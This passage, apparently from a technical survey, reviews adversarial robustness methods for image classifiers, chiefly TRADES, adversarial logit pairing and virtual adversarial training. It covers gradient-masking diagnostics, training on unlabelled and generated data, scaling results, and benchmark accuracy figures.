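AutoAttack's other two attacks barely lowered accuracy any further. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, left 53.45% accuracy on its own. Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search, left 59.43%. Every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did, so there is no sign of gradient masking. By contrast, another defence that Croce and Hein tested at the same budget had 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

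Later attacks have hardly lowered the TRADES figure. The best entry on the leaderboard, from December 2020, left accuracy at 52.92%. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduced a loss designed to reduce rounding errors, and 100 attack steps with it left accuracy at 53.27%. This is close to the AutoAttack result, though no lower, and took about a fiftieth of the computation.

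Attacks with similar names can differ in strength. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack in the original tests left the β = 6 network with 81.24% accuracy, while PGD with the C&W loss left 53.94% in the 2025 test. The original C&W attack minimises the L2 length of the perturbation, so many of its perturbations probably exceeded the L∞ limit on some pixels and did not count.

The 53.08% accuracy was measured at a budget of 0.031, about 1% smaller than the usual 8/255. Tables often list the network beside others tested at 8/255, which gives it a slight advantage. In the repeated TRADES runs of Pang, Yang and colleagues, average accuracy differed by about a third of a point between the two budgets. That difference is small compared with the network's nine-point lead over the public PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues (44.04% under AutoAttack), but larger than many of the improvements reported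 for newer methods.

On MNIST, the TRADES network's robust accuracy fell from 96.07% under PGD-40 to about 92.8% under AutoAttack and 92.46% under the strongest listed attack. Square Attack was stronger than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, which can be a sign of gradient masking. But the same was true of the PGD-trained MNIST network, so the TRADES penalty is probably not the cause.

All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A guaranteed lower bound is available only for a modified classifier and a much smaller perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues list a combination of TRADES with random smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This combination had 78.7% clean accuracy and 62.6% certified accuracy at an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

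### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing has a penalty much like that of TRADES, but its reported robustness did not survive stronger attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the distance between the logits z of a clean image and the logits z′ of its perturbed copy:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × L2 distance between z and z′

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" trained networks with cross-entropy on both clean and perturbed images, plus a penalty on the difference between the logits of each clean image and its perturbed version. On ImageNet, it reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks of at most ten steps with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty.

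Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a released ImageNet network. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it assigned the attacker's chosen label to 98.6% of the images. An attack that accepted any wrong label reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Plots showed that the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, which slowed PGD but did not stop it. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks.

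#### How it differs from TRADES

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues pushed each image towards one chosen wrong class during training, because an attack free to choose any class might just confuse two similar breeds of dog. A network trained this way can learn to resist a push from "terrier" to "teapot" and still be easy to push from "terrier" to "spaniel". TRADES instead searches for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, without targeting a particular class.

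The penalties also differ in that adding 2 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero but the L2 distance between the logits is not. Both penalties can be small even when the prediction changes. With two classes, changing the logits from (0.1, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1) reverses the prediction, but the L2 distance is only 0.28 and the KL divergence only 0.02. A network can therefore reduce either penalty by making its outputs less confident, without moving its decision boundary away from the data.

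#### Tests on smaller datasets

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested logit pairing and logit squeezing on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Logit squeezing, introduced in the same paper as logit pairing, penalises large logits on clean images and takes less compute. The strongest attack used larger steps, hundreds of iterations and many random restarts, up to 10,000 on MNIST. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other two datasets.

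| Dataset and training | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, clean loss with adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean loss with adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
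| Tiny ImageNet, PGD adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean loss with adversarial logit pairing | 17.2% | 0.8% |

The combination of a clean loss with adversarial logit pairing is the closest to TRADES. It was at least as robust as PGD adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it lost almost all its accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet, where the perturbations used in training pushed each image towards its least likely class. PGD adversarial training used the same kind of perturbations there and kept 16.3% accuracy, so they alone don't explain the failure. A penalty on pairs of outputs can therefore make a network robust in some settings and help very little in others.

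Logit squeezing is the clearest case of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest accuracy under default PGD and the lowest under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues found that, for some images, PGD succeeded from only a few starting points.

### TRADES runs that look more robust than they are

The released TRADES network passed these tests, but some TRADES runs do not. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, published in 2024, reports runs whose accuracy under ten-step PGD is far above their accuracy under AutoAttack. In one pair of CIFAR-100 runs that differed only in the random seed, the normal run had 24.4% accuracy under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while the unstable run had 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack.

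A gap of three to five points between accuracy under weaker and stronger attacks is normal. *ExGrad* (2026) lists networks trained with PGD adversarial training at 55.21% accuracy under PGD-20 and 51.84% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and at 28.82% and 24.42% on CIFAR-100. The gap in the unstable TRADES runs averaged almost 15 points.

#### Conditions

The experiments used a ResNet-18 and ten runs for each combination of settings. A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate.

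| Batch size and learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 images, 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 images, 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 images, 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256 images, 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512 images, 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A low β, small batches, a high learning rate and more classes all made instability more likely. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none was at higher values. Even when the learning rate was lowered during training, as most researchers do, all three CIFAR-100 runs at β = 1 were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. At β = 3 and β = 6, none of the three runs was unstable.

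#### Signs of gradient masking

The clearest sign is that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy more than PGD did. In the unstable run above, it reduced accuracy to 12.2%. Plots also showed a jagged loss surface around the images.

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how far an attack is from converging. If g is the loss gradient at the perturbed image and δ is the perturbation, then for an L∞ budget

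FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. FOSC is zero when every pixel has already moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. With two pixels, ε = 0.03 and g = (2, −1), the perturbation (0.03, −0.03) gives 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. The perturbation (0.03, 0.03) gives 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, because the second pixel is at the wrong limit. In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

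At times during that run, the network classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones, so the TRADES search was making images easier to classify. The KL penalty's gradient also spiked in several batches, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed steady. Both suggest that the network had learned to make this particular search fail.

In Durgule's small Fashion-MNIST networks, the loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked much alike even when robust accuracy was quite different. The number of steps before an attack succeeded distinguished the networks better. A diagnostic like FOSC can flag a suspicious run, but measuring the network's robustness still requires a second kind of attack.

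#### The proposed remedy

Some unstable runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large weight update, which briefly lowered clean accuracy. The remedy tries to cause such an update deliberately:

1. After each epoch, compute FOSC on the validation images.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, don't save that epoch's weights as the best so far.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.

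The table gives average results on CIFAR-100 with β = 3. The last row shows the unstable runs repeated with the same seeds and with the remedy applied.

| Runs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Unstable | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

The remedy restored normal robustness, but clean accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than in normal runs. Adversarial weight perturbation did not prevent the instability.

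The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline for problems with many classes. This is too broad for the usual β = 6, where only two of fifty CIFAR-100 runs with a constant learning rate were unstable. But instability is a real problem at low β, and it can also make TRADES look worse than it is. Choosing the final weights by PGD accuracy favours epochs in which gradient masking has inflated that accuracy. Those weights then score poorly under AutoAttack, so a competing method seems much more robust by comparison.

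No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, and low values of β remain in use. For example, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fixed β at 1 to avoid tuning an extra setting for TRADES. It used much larger images (224 by 224 pixels), so the CIFAR-100 failure rate may not apply.

Checks for gradient masking vary in strength. *MemLoss* (2025) raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 on a network trained with a TRADES-based method, and robust accuracy fell only from 52.23% to 52.10%. This doesn't rule out masking, because PGD can also stop making progress early on a jagged loss surface. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* offers better evidence against masking for its own TRADES-like loss. FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two versions of Auto-PGD had missed, and a separate set of strong attacks gave a robust accuracy of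 50.44%, compared with 50.45% for AutoAttack.

### Other norms and recent black-box attacks

Robustness under one norm guarantees only a little robustness under another. A perturbation's L∞ length never exceeds its L2 length, so the released CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under an L2 budget of 0.031 is at least as high as under an L∞ budget of 0.031, apart from any errors the attacks missed. The usual L2 budget is about 0.5, which allows much larger changes to single pixels than those used in training.

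The original paper reports only one accuracy figure for an L2 budget, and the budget is so small that the result provides little evidence of L2 robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then attacked it using C&W at a listed L2 budget of 0.005. Accuracy was 99.46%, compared with 99.48% on clean images. An L2 distance of 0.005 is equivalent to changing one pixel by about one brightness level out of 255. The listed budget may instead be an average per pixel, which would make the total distance about 0.14, still far below the 2.0 that worked best for VAT on MNIST. The NeurIPS challenge measured L2 distances on a harder dataset, but the paper doesn't state which norm was used to train the winning network, so the win doesn't show that robustness transfers between norms.

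More recently, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran thirteen black-box attacks against robust ImageNet networks in *RobustBlack*, at an L∞ budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest, changed the prediction on 87.39% of images for an ordinary network but only 2.17% for an adversarially trained one from 2020. Networks that did well under AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better, so white-box tests were a reasonable guide to black-box robustness as well.

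An attacker can do better by computing the perturbations on a robust network. With robust sources, the success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several source networks, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust targets. Djilani and colleagues measured an average gain of 6.49 points across attacks and targets. The 2019 TRADES tests had found a similar difference on CIFAR-10, where perturbations from a robust network lowered TRADES's accuracy by 18.5 points and those from an ordinary network lowered it by only one.

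## Experiments with unlabelled and generated training data

The penalties in VAT and TRADES don't use labels, so they can be computed on unlabelled images. Researchers used this property of VAT to raise clean accuracy when labels were scarce. Since 2019, they have used extra images mainly to raise robust accuracy, and these images have raised it far more than changes to the loss have.

### Clean accuracy with few labels

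In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. For VAT on MNIST, Miyato and colleagues computed the cross-entropy on 64 labelled images per update and the penalty on a separate batch of 256 images.

One demonstration of virtual adversarial training used 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in the plane. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through the middle of some clusters. The method's penalty is largest near the boundary, so training pushed the boundary out of the clusters and into the gaps between them. Each cluster then took the label of the few labelled points inside it. This only works if the classes form separate clusters.

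The table gives error rates on unmodified test images. The MNIST network was fully connected, and the others were convolutional. Augmentation here means shifting images slightly and, on CIFAR-10, mirroring them.

| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation training | 6.81% | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| VAT | 1.36% | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| VAT, larger network | not reported | 5.77% | 14.18% |
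| The same with an entropy term | not reported | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| The same with augmentation only | not reported | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| The same with both | not reported | 3.86% | 10.55% |

Searching for the worst perturbation lowered the CIFAR-10 error by 3.7 points when only some training images had labels, compared with 0.5 points when all 50,000 did. On MNIST with 100 labels, VAT did not beat a generative adversarial network that had already reached 0.93% error.

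#### The entropy term

The entropy of a prediction, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how uncertain the prediction is. The entropy is 0.80 for the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 0.11 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Miyato and colleagues added the average entropy over all labelled and unlabelled images to the loss.

The VAT penalty is zero if the network makes the same uncertain prediction for every input, so it does not encourage confident predictions. The entropy term does, but it favours confidence whether or not the predicted class is correct, so it helps only when most predictions on unlabelled images are already right.

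#### Text

Words are discrete, so VAT can't perturb them by a small amount. In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow instead perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network. They first normalised the embeddings, because a network could otherwise make any perturbation of fixed size negligible by enlarging its embeddings. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, VAT lowered the test error from 7.39% to 5.91%, while random perturbations lowered it only to 6.78%.

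#### The 2018 re-evaluation and later methods

Papers on semi-supervised learning often used different networks and put little effort into tuning the baseline. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the main methods with the same network and equal tuning. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 20.26% with labelled images alone, 13.86% with VAT, and 13.13% with VAT plus the entropy term, the lowest among the methods they compared.

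The same experiments also showed limits to semi-supervised training. A network trained first on ImageNet and then on the 4,000 labelled images reached about 12% error without any unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. When many of the unlabelled images came from classes outside the task, semi-supervised training could give worse results than training on the labelled images alone.

Methods based on strong image augmentation have since replaced VAT on image benchmarks. FixMatch, from 2020, predicts a class for a lightly altered image, keeps the prediction if its probability is at least 0.95, and trains the network to predict the same class for a heavily distorted copy. Its error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was about 4.3%. FixMatch needs distortions that preserve the label, which are easier to find for photographs than for radio signals or time series. This may be why VAT is still used for radio signals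 and time series.

### Why robustness needs more data

TRADES networks have much higher robust accuracy on training images than on new ones, and more training images should narrow this gap. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues used a simple model to show why robust accuracy may require more training images than clean accuracy does.

Each input is a vector of d coordinates, equal to μ plus random noise for the positive class and −μ plus noise for the negative class. In this example, μ is all ones, d = 10,000, and the noise has standard deviation 10 in each coordinate. A simple linear classifier multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the average as its weights θ. It predicts the class of an input x from the sign of θᵀx.

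With one training example, the classifier is right on about 84% of new inputs. But an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can lower the score of any positive input by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights increases that sum without making the classifier more accurate. At ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about four times its average value, so robust accuracy is nearly zero. Averaging 100 examples divides the noise in the weights by ten and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

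The extra examples don't need true labels. Suppose the one-example classifier labels the new inputs and is wrong 16% of the time. The average of the inputs times these labels is then roughly 0.84μ − 0.16μ = 0.68μ, plus noise. This average is shorter than μ but points the same way, and the length of the weights doesn't affect a linear classifier's predictions. About twice as many examples are needed to make up for the wrong labels.

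Three groups proved versions of this result independently in 2019. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) showed that the number of unlabelled examples needed matches the number of labelled ones up to a constant factor. For a fixed budget and a single labelled example, the number of unlabelled examples needed grows with √d. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used a different algorithm, and its theorem for that algorithm requires a number of unlabelled examples that grows with d.

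Zhai and colleagues also proved a bound for any distribution. With high probability, robust error is at most the sum of

- the share of inputs whose prediction some perturbation within the budget can change;
- the error on the labelled training images;
- a term that depends on how flexible the classifier is and how many labelled images there are.

Only the first part of the bound involves perturbations, and it needs no labels. The bound resembles the one behind TRADES, but it separates the roles of labelled and unlabelled data. Like other bounds of this type, it is probably too loose to predict the actual accuracy of large networks.

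### Robust training on unlabelled photographs

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of using unlabelled images. The first applies the VAT penalty with the clean prediction held fixed, but uses ten PGD steps to search for the perturbation. The second labels the images once with an ordinary network, then runs PGD adversarial training on these pseudo-labels. Combining the two worked best.

One experiment used 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and treated another 32,000 training images as unlabelled. Under a 20-step attack, robust accuracy was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% with the combined method, and 55.5% when all 36,000 images had their true labels. On SVHN, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%.

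The paper reports that unlabelled data captured over 97% of the improvement from labelled data, but that figure appears to be the ratio of the two final accuracies. Unlabelled data captured about 94% of the improvement itself on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN.

The experiments also included VAT, with its search replaced by one signed gradient step for the L∞ budget. The ten-step version's robust accuracy was 6.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 higher on SVHN. VAT was originally meant to improve clean accuracy, for which one step is enough, but adversarial defence benefits from a stronger search.

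#### Pseudo-labels or the penalty alone

Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added new photographs. In their version of robust self-training, they used an ordinary network with 96.0% clean accuracy to pseudo-label the new photographs, then trained the robust network on all the images with the TRADES loss and β = 6.

The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. After near-copies of test images were removed, a classifier selected the 50,000 most likely images for each class. Many of the images it labelled as frogs and deer showed something else.

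The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts, at a budget of 8/255. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s except the released TRADES network, which is slightly larger.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Released TRADES network | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, retrained with early stopping | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| TRADES, with only the penalty on the extra images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
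| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training with pseudo-labels | 96.4% | 0% |

Carmon and colleagues reported a gain of seven points for their self-trained network over the released TRADES network. The gain over the retrained network of the same size is 8.4 points. Under the stronger attacks in AutoAttack, the self-trained network has 59.53% accuracy, still more than six points above the released TRADES network.

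The third and fourth rows differ only in the cross-entropy on pseudo-labels, which adds 6.0 points of robust accuracy. Applying the penalty to unlabelled images, which is possible because it needs no labels, therefore gave only a small part of the benefit. This is likely because the pseudo-labels were more accurate targets. They came from an ordinary network with 96% clean accuracy, while the penalty uses the robust network's predictions, which are right only about 83% of the time.

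On a smaller network, the entropy term lowered robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4% with a weight of 0.6 and to 15.4% with a weight of 3. Clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 60.0% and 19.1%, respectively. A robust network's low confidence about an image is often justified, and training it to be more confident may reinforce its mistakes.

Uesato and colleagues saw another failure when they let the clean prediction change during the weight update, as TRADES does. The network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images, and test accuracy stayed close to chance. Either fixing the clean prediction or using a pseudo-label prevented this. Carmon and colleagues tried both changing and fixed clean predictions and found no difference, so the failure seems to depend on other settings, perhaps the weight on the unlabelled images.

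#### How accurate the labels must be

Pseudo-labels can be useful even when many of them are wrong. When Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate of the labelling network, robust accuracy barely changed for error rates between 7% and 23%. Even with 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than when training without unlabelled images. With 8,000 true labels, robust self-training matched the robust accuracy of earlier methods that used all 50,000.

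SVHN gives the cleanest comparison of pseudo-labels with true labels, because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Carmon and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and measured 75.3% robust accuracy without these images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. Adding the images with pseudo-labels therefore gave almost all the improvement that adding them with true labels did.

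#### Which images help

Adding more images eventually brings in less relevant ones. In the experiments of Carmon and colleagues, 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000. When only half of the 500,000 were relevant, the network still became noticeably more robust, but wholly irrelevant images gave almost no improvement. In their theoretical model, if a fraction *a* of the unlabelled examples is relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/*a*², so four times as many are needed when half are relevant.

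Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with a slightly different classifier and trained their models with PGD adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 extra images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The original 500,000 gave 58.41%, so changing the classifier mattered more than doubling the number of images. Giving the extra images 70% of each batch instead of half added another 0.95 points.

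The measured gain also depends on the attack. Uesato and colleagues used 200,000 additional photographs to train a network of the same depth as the released TRADES network. Its robust accuracy was 5.1 points higher than the TRADES network's under the 20-step attack, but only 0.8 points higher under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that tries every wrong class. During training, they searched for perturbations with a margin loss, the difference between the correct logit and the largest other one. Gowal and colleagues later found that this loss can cause gradient masking. When they used it in PGD training with extra data, robust accuracy was 61.53% under 40-step PGD but only 55.18% under stronger attacks.

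Certified accuracy can't be inflated in this way. Carmon and colleagues raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8% with a version of robust self-training that uses randomized smoothing.

### Images from generative models

In 2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images because it contained offensive labels and pictures. Researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can generate millions more.

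Rebuffi and colleagues reached 64.20% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2021 with a million generated images, and Gowal's team reached 66.10% later that year with 100 million. Both used the TRADES loss and a WideResNet-70-16. The same architecture had reached 65.88% with 500,000 real photographs, so generated images could replace real ones, although it took far more of them and the training recipes differed in other ways.

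Pang and colleagues trained on a million generated images and found that the best β was lower than before. On large networks, a β of 3 or 4 gave higher clean accuracy than 6 and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack. The trade-off was steeper in the sweep on CIFAR-10 alone, so the usual value of 6 may be too high when extra data are available.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) achieved a larger improvement with a newer diffusion model, the elucidating diffusion model (EDM). EDM generates an image for a requested class, so each image comes with a label. The paper used TRADES with β = 5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 6 on SVHN and 8 on Tiny ImageNet. With 50 million generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

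In these experiments, an epoch was 50,000 images regardless of how many were available. With a million generated images, each epoch drew 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. With more than a million, the share of originals fell from 30% to 20%. Training compute therefore depended on the number of epochs, not on the number of generated images.

Long training is necessary to benefit from so many images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million EDM images for 2,400 epochs reached 67.31% under AutoAttack. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023), a TRADES network of the same size with the same number of EDM images reached only 63.03% after 400 epochs. If each epoch used 40,000 generated images, training used 16 million in total and left some of the 20 million out.

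#### The scaling study

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this approach could go by training networks of many sizes on generated data of varying amount and quality. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from these three factors, and found that earlier record-holding networks had used computation inefficiently. By balancing network size and data better, they beat the previous record with 20% less training computation and 70% less computation per prediction.

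Its largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with the TRADES loss, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, and that getting far beyond 74% by scaling alone would be impractical.

Based on a small test with attacked images that had fooled the network, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within 8/255 change what a 32 by 32 pixel picture appears to show. This weakens the usual assumption that the budget is too small to change the true label. The 90% estimate is less certain than the measured results because it relies on few human judgements and on an extrapolation well beyond the trained networks.

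#### Why larger networks help

Large networks can learn images that small ones can't. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used six training methods to train 60 robust networks for each of several architectures, then counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. The images that only small networks miss are therefore not simply mislabelled or unreadable.

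Lee and Chung tried to transfer robustness from large networks to smaller ones by training the small networks on the large ones' predictions. They used networks from Bartoldson, Gowal and Rebuffi as teachers and found that a more robust teacher often failed to help and sometimes did harm. They argue that a confident teacher causes the small network to memorise noise in images it can't learn robustly.

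### The decoupled KL loss

Cui and colleagues changed the TRADES penalty itself. With clean logits z, perturbed logits z′ and clean probabilities p, its gradient for the perturbed logits is that of cross-entropy with p as a fixed label. Its gradient for the clean logits is that of the weighted squared error

¼ Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ ( (zᵢ − zⱼ) − (z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ) )²

with the weights pᵢpⱼ and the perturbed logits held constant. The squared error compares the gap between each pair of logits before and after the perturbation. Writing the two parts separately gives exactly the same training as KL divergence, but it allows the designer to change each part.

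The new loss makes two changes:

- **The squared error also moves the perturbed logits.** In the worked example for TRADES, with a clean logit of 1 and a perturbed logit of 0.3, the penalty's gradient on the perturbed logit was −0.157. With equal weights on the two parts, the squared error adds −0.138, which nearly doubles the pull towards the clean prediction.
- **The weights come from the average prediction for the image's class.** In ordinary KL divergence, an image that the network badly misjudges sets its own weights. The class average is steadier.

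A WideResNet-28-10 trained with the decoupled loss and 20 million EDM images reached 67.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 67.31% for ordinary TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.44% for TRADES. The 0.42-point gain under AutoAttack is less than twice the standard deviation that Gowal and colleagues measured between repeated runs of one recipe, so a single comparison is weak evidence that the new loss is better in this setting.

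### The contributions of loss, data and network size

The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031 for the 2019 TRADES network). All the models were trained with the TRADES loss.

| Network | Extra images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 real | 65.88% |
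| Gowal's team, 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, WideResNet-94-16 | generated | 73.71% |

The 2024 network's robust accuracy is 20.6 points higher than the original's, which amounts to 44% fewer errors under attack. Since the form of the loss stayed the same, the improvement came from data, network size and other changes to training. RobustBench marks entries that use outside data, because a network trained on 500,000 extra photographs has an advantage over one trained without them.

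Gowal and colleagues ran controlled experiments that separate some of these contributions. The first four rows below use a WideResNet-28-10. The last two start from the network of Carmon and colleagues, and both use the same 500,000 photographs.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training to TRADES, without extra images | 50.80% → 51.91% | 1.11 |
| PGD training to TRADES, with extra images | 58.41% → 59.45% | 1.04 |
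| Adding 500,000 photographs to PGD training | 50.80% → 58.41% | 7.61 |
| Adding 500,000 photographs to TRADES | 51.91% → 59.45% | 7.54 |
| Weight averaging, SiLU and other recipe changes | 59.53% → 62.80% | 3.27 |
| Network with seven times as many weights | 62.80% → 65.88% | 3.08 |

The extra photographs gave about seven times the gain of switching to TRADES, and the two gains were almost independent. When both methods used the photographs, TRADES (88.36%) still had lower clean accuracy than PGD training (90.93%).

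Some refinements that helped on CIFAR-10 alone were less helpful or even harmful with more data. Using the true label in the TRADES search raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 alone but lowered it by 0.47 points with the extra photographs. The benefit of weight averaging fell by about half, to 0.73 points, probably because the extra data had already reduced robust overfitting.

The benefits of a larger network and of more data also depend on each other. Without extra images, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.34 points. But with 200,000 extra photographs, Uesato and colleagues found that their network underfitted, with low robust accuracy even on its training images. Tripling its depth raised accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from 53.35% to 56.30%.

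## TRADES and VAT as baselines for newer defences

Researchers usually compare new defences with TRADES and occasionally with VAT. The improvement they report depends partly on how they trained and attacked these baselines.

### A random forest on top of a trained network

Cohen and Giryes (2021), in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, used both methods as baselines. Their own defence, augmented random forest (ARF), leaves the trained network unchanged and classifies an image as follows:

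1. Make 256 altered copies of the image, with random changes in colour, rotation, position, size and sharpness, plus a little noise.
2. Run every copy through the network and collect the logits. On CIFAR-10, this gives 2,560 numbers.
3. Pass these numbers to a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote on the class.

The method relies on the area around a perturbed image still containing enough information to recover the correct label. For CIFAR-10, the forest was fitted on 7,500 of the test images, both clean and perturbed by ten attacks, and tested on the other 2,500. Fitting took 71 seconds. Prediction is slow because making the copies of one Tiny ImageNet image took about 3.3 seconds.

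#### How they trained the baselines

All the CIFAR-10 results below are for a ResNet-34. For TRADES, Cohen and Giryes used β = 1, an L∞ budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.007. For VAT, they set α to 1 but gave ε as 0.031 in one place and as 1 (or 3 for SVHN) in another. The appendix lists VAT results for several values of ε, and the CIFAR-10 row for ε = 1 matches the VAT figures in the main results. The VAT budget was therefore an L2 length of 1, and 0.031 was the L∞ budget of the attacks.

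They chose ε for the highest accuracy under PGD at 0.031. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

| VAT ε | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.16% | 66.44% | 1.92% |
| 1 | 94.00% | 82.12% | 20.08% |
| 2 | 94.76% | 26.28% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 89.80% | 72.08% | 11.28% |

Robust accuracy falls almost to zero at ε = 2 and partly recovers at ε = 8. CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern, with 15.20%, 1.48% and 15.16% at ε = 1, 2 and 8. The results also vary widely between networks. On SVHN, VAT with ε = 3 had 43.28% accuracy under PGD on a ResNet-34, but 0.20% on a ResNet-50. One possible explanation is that VAT's search takes only one step, so a network can become robust to perturbations of one length but remain sensitive to others, as in catastrophic overfitting.

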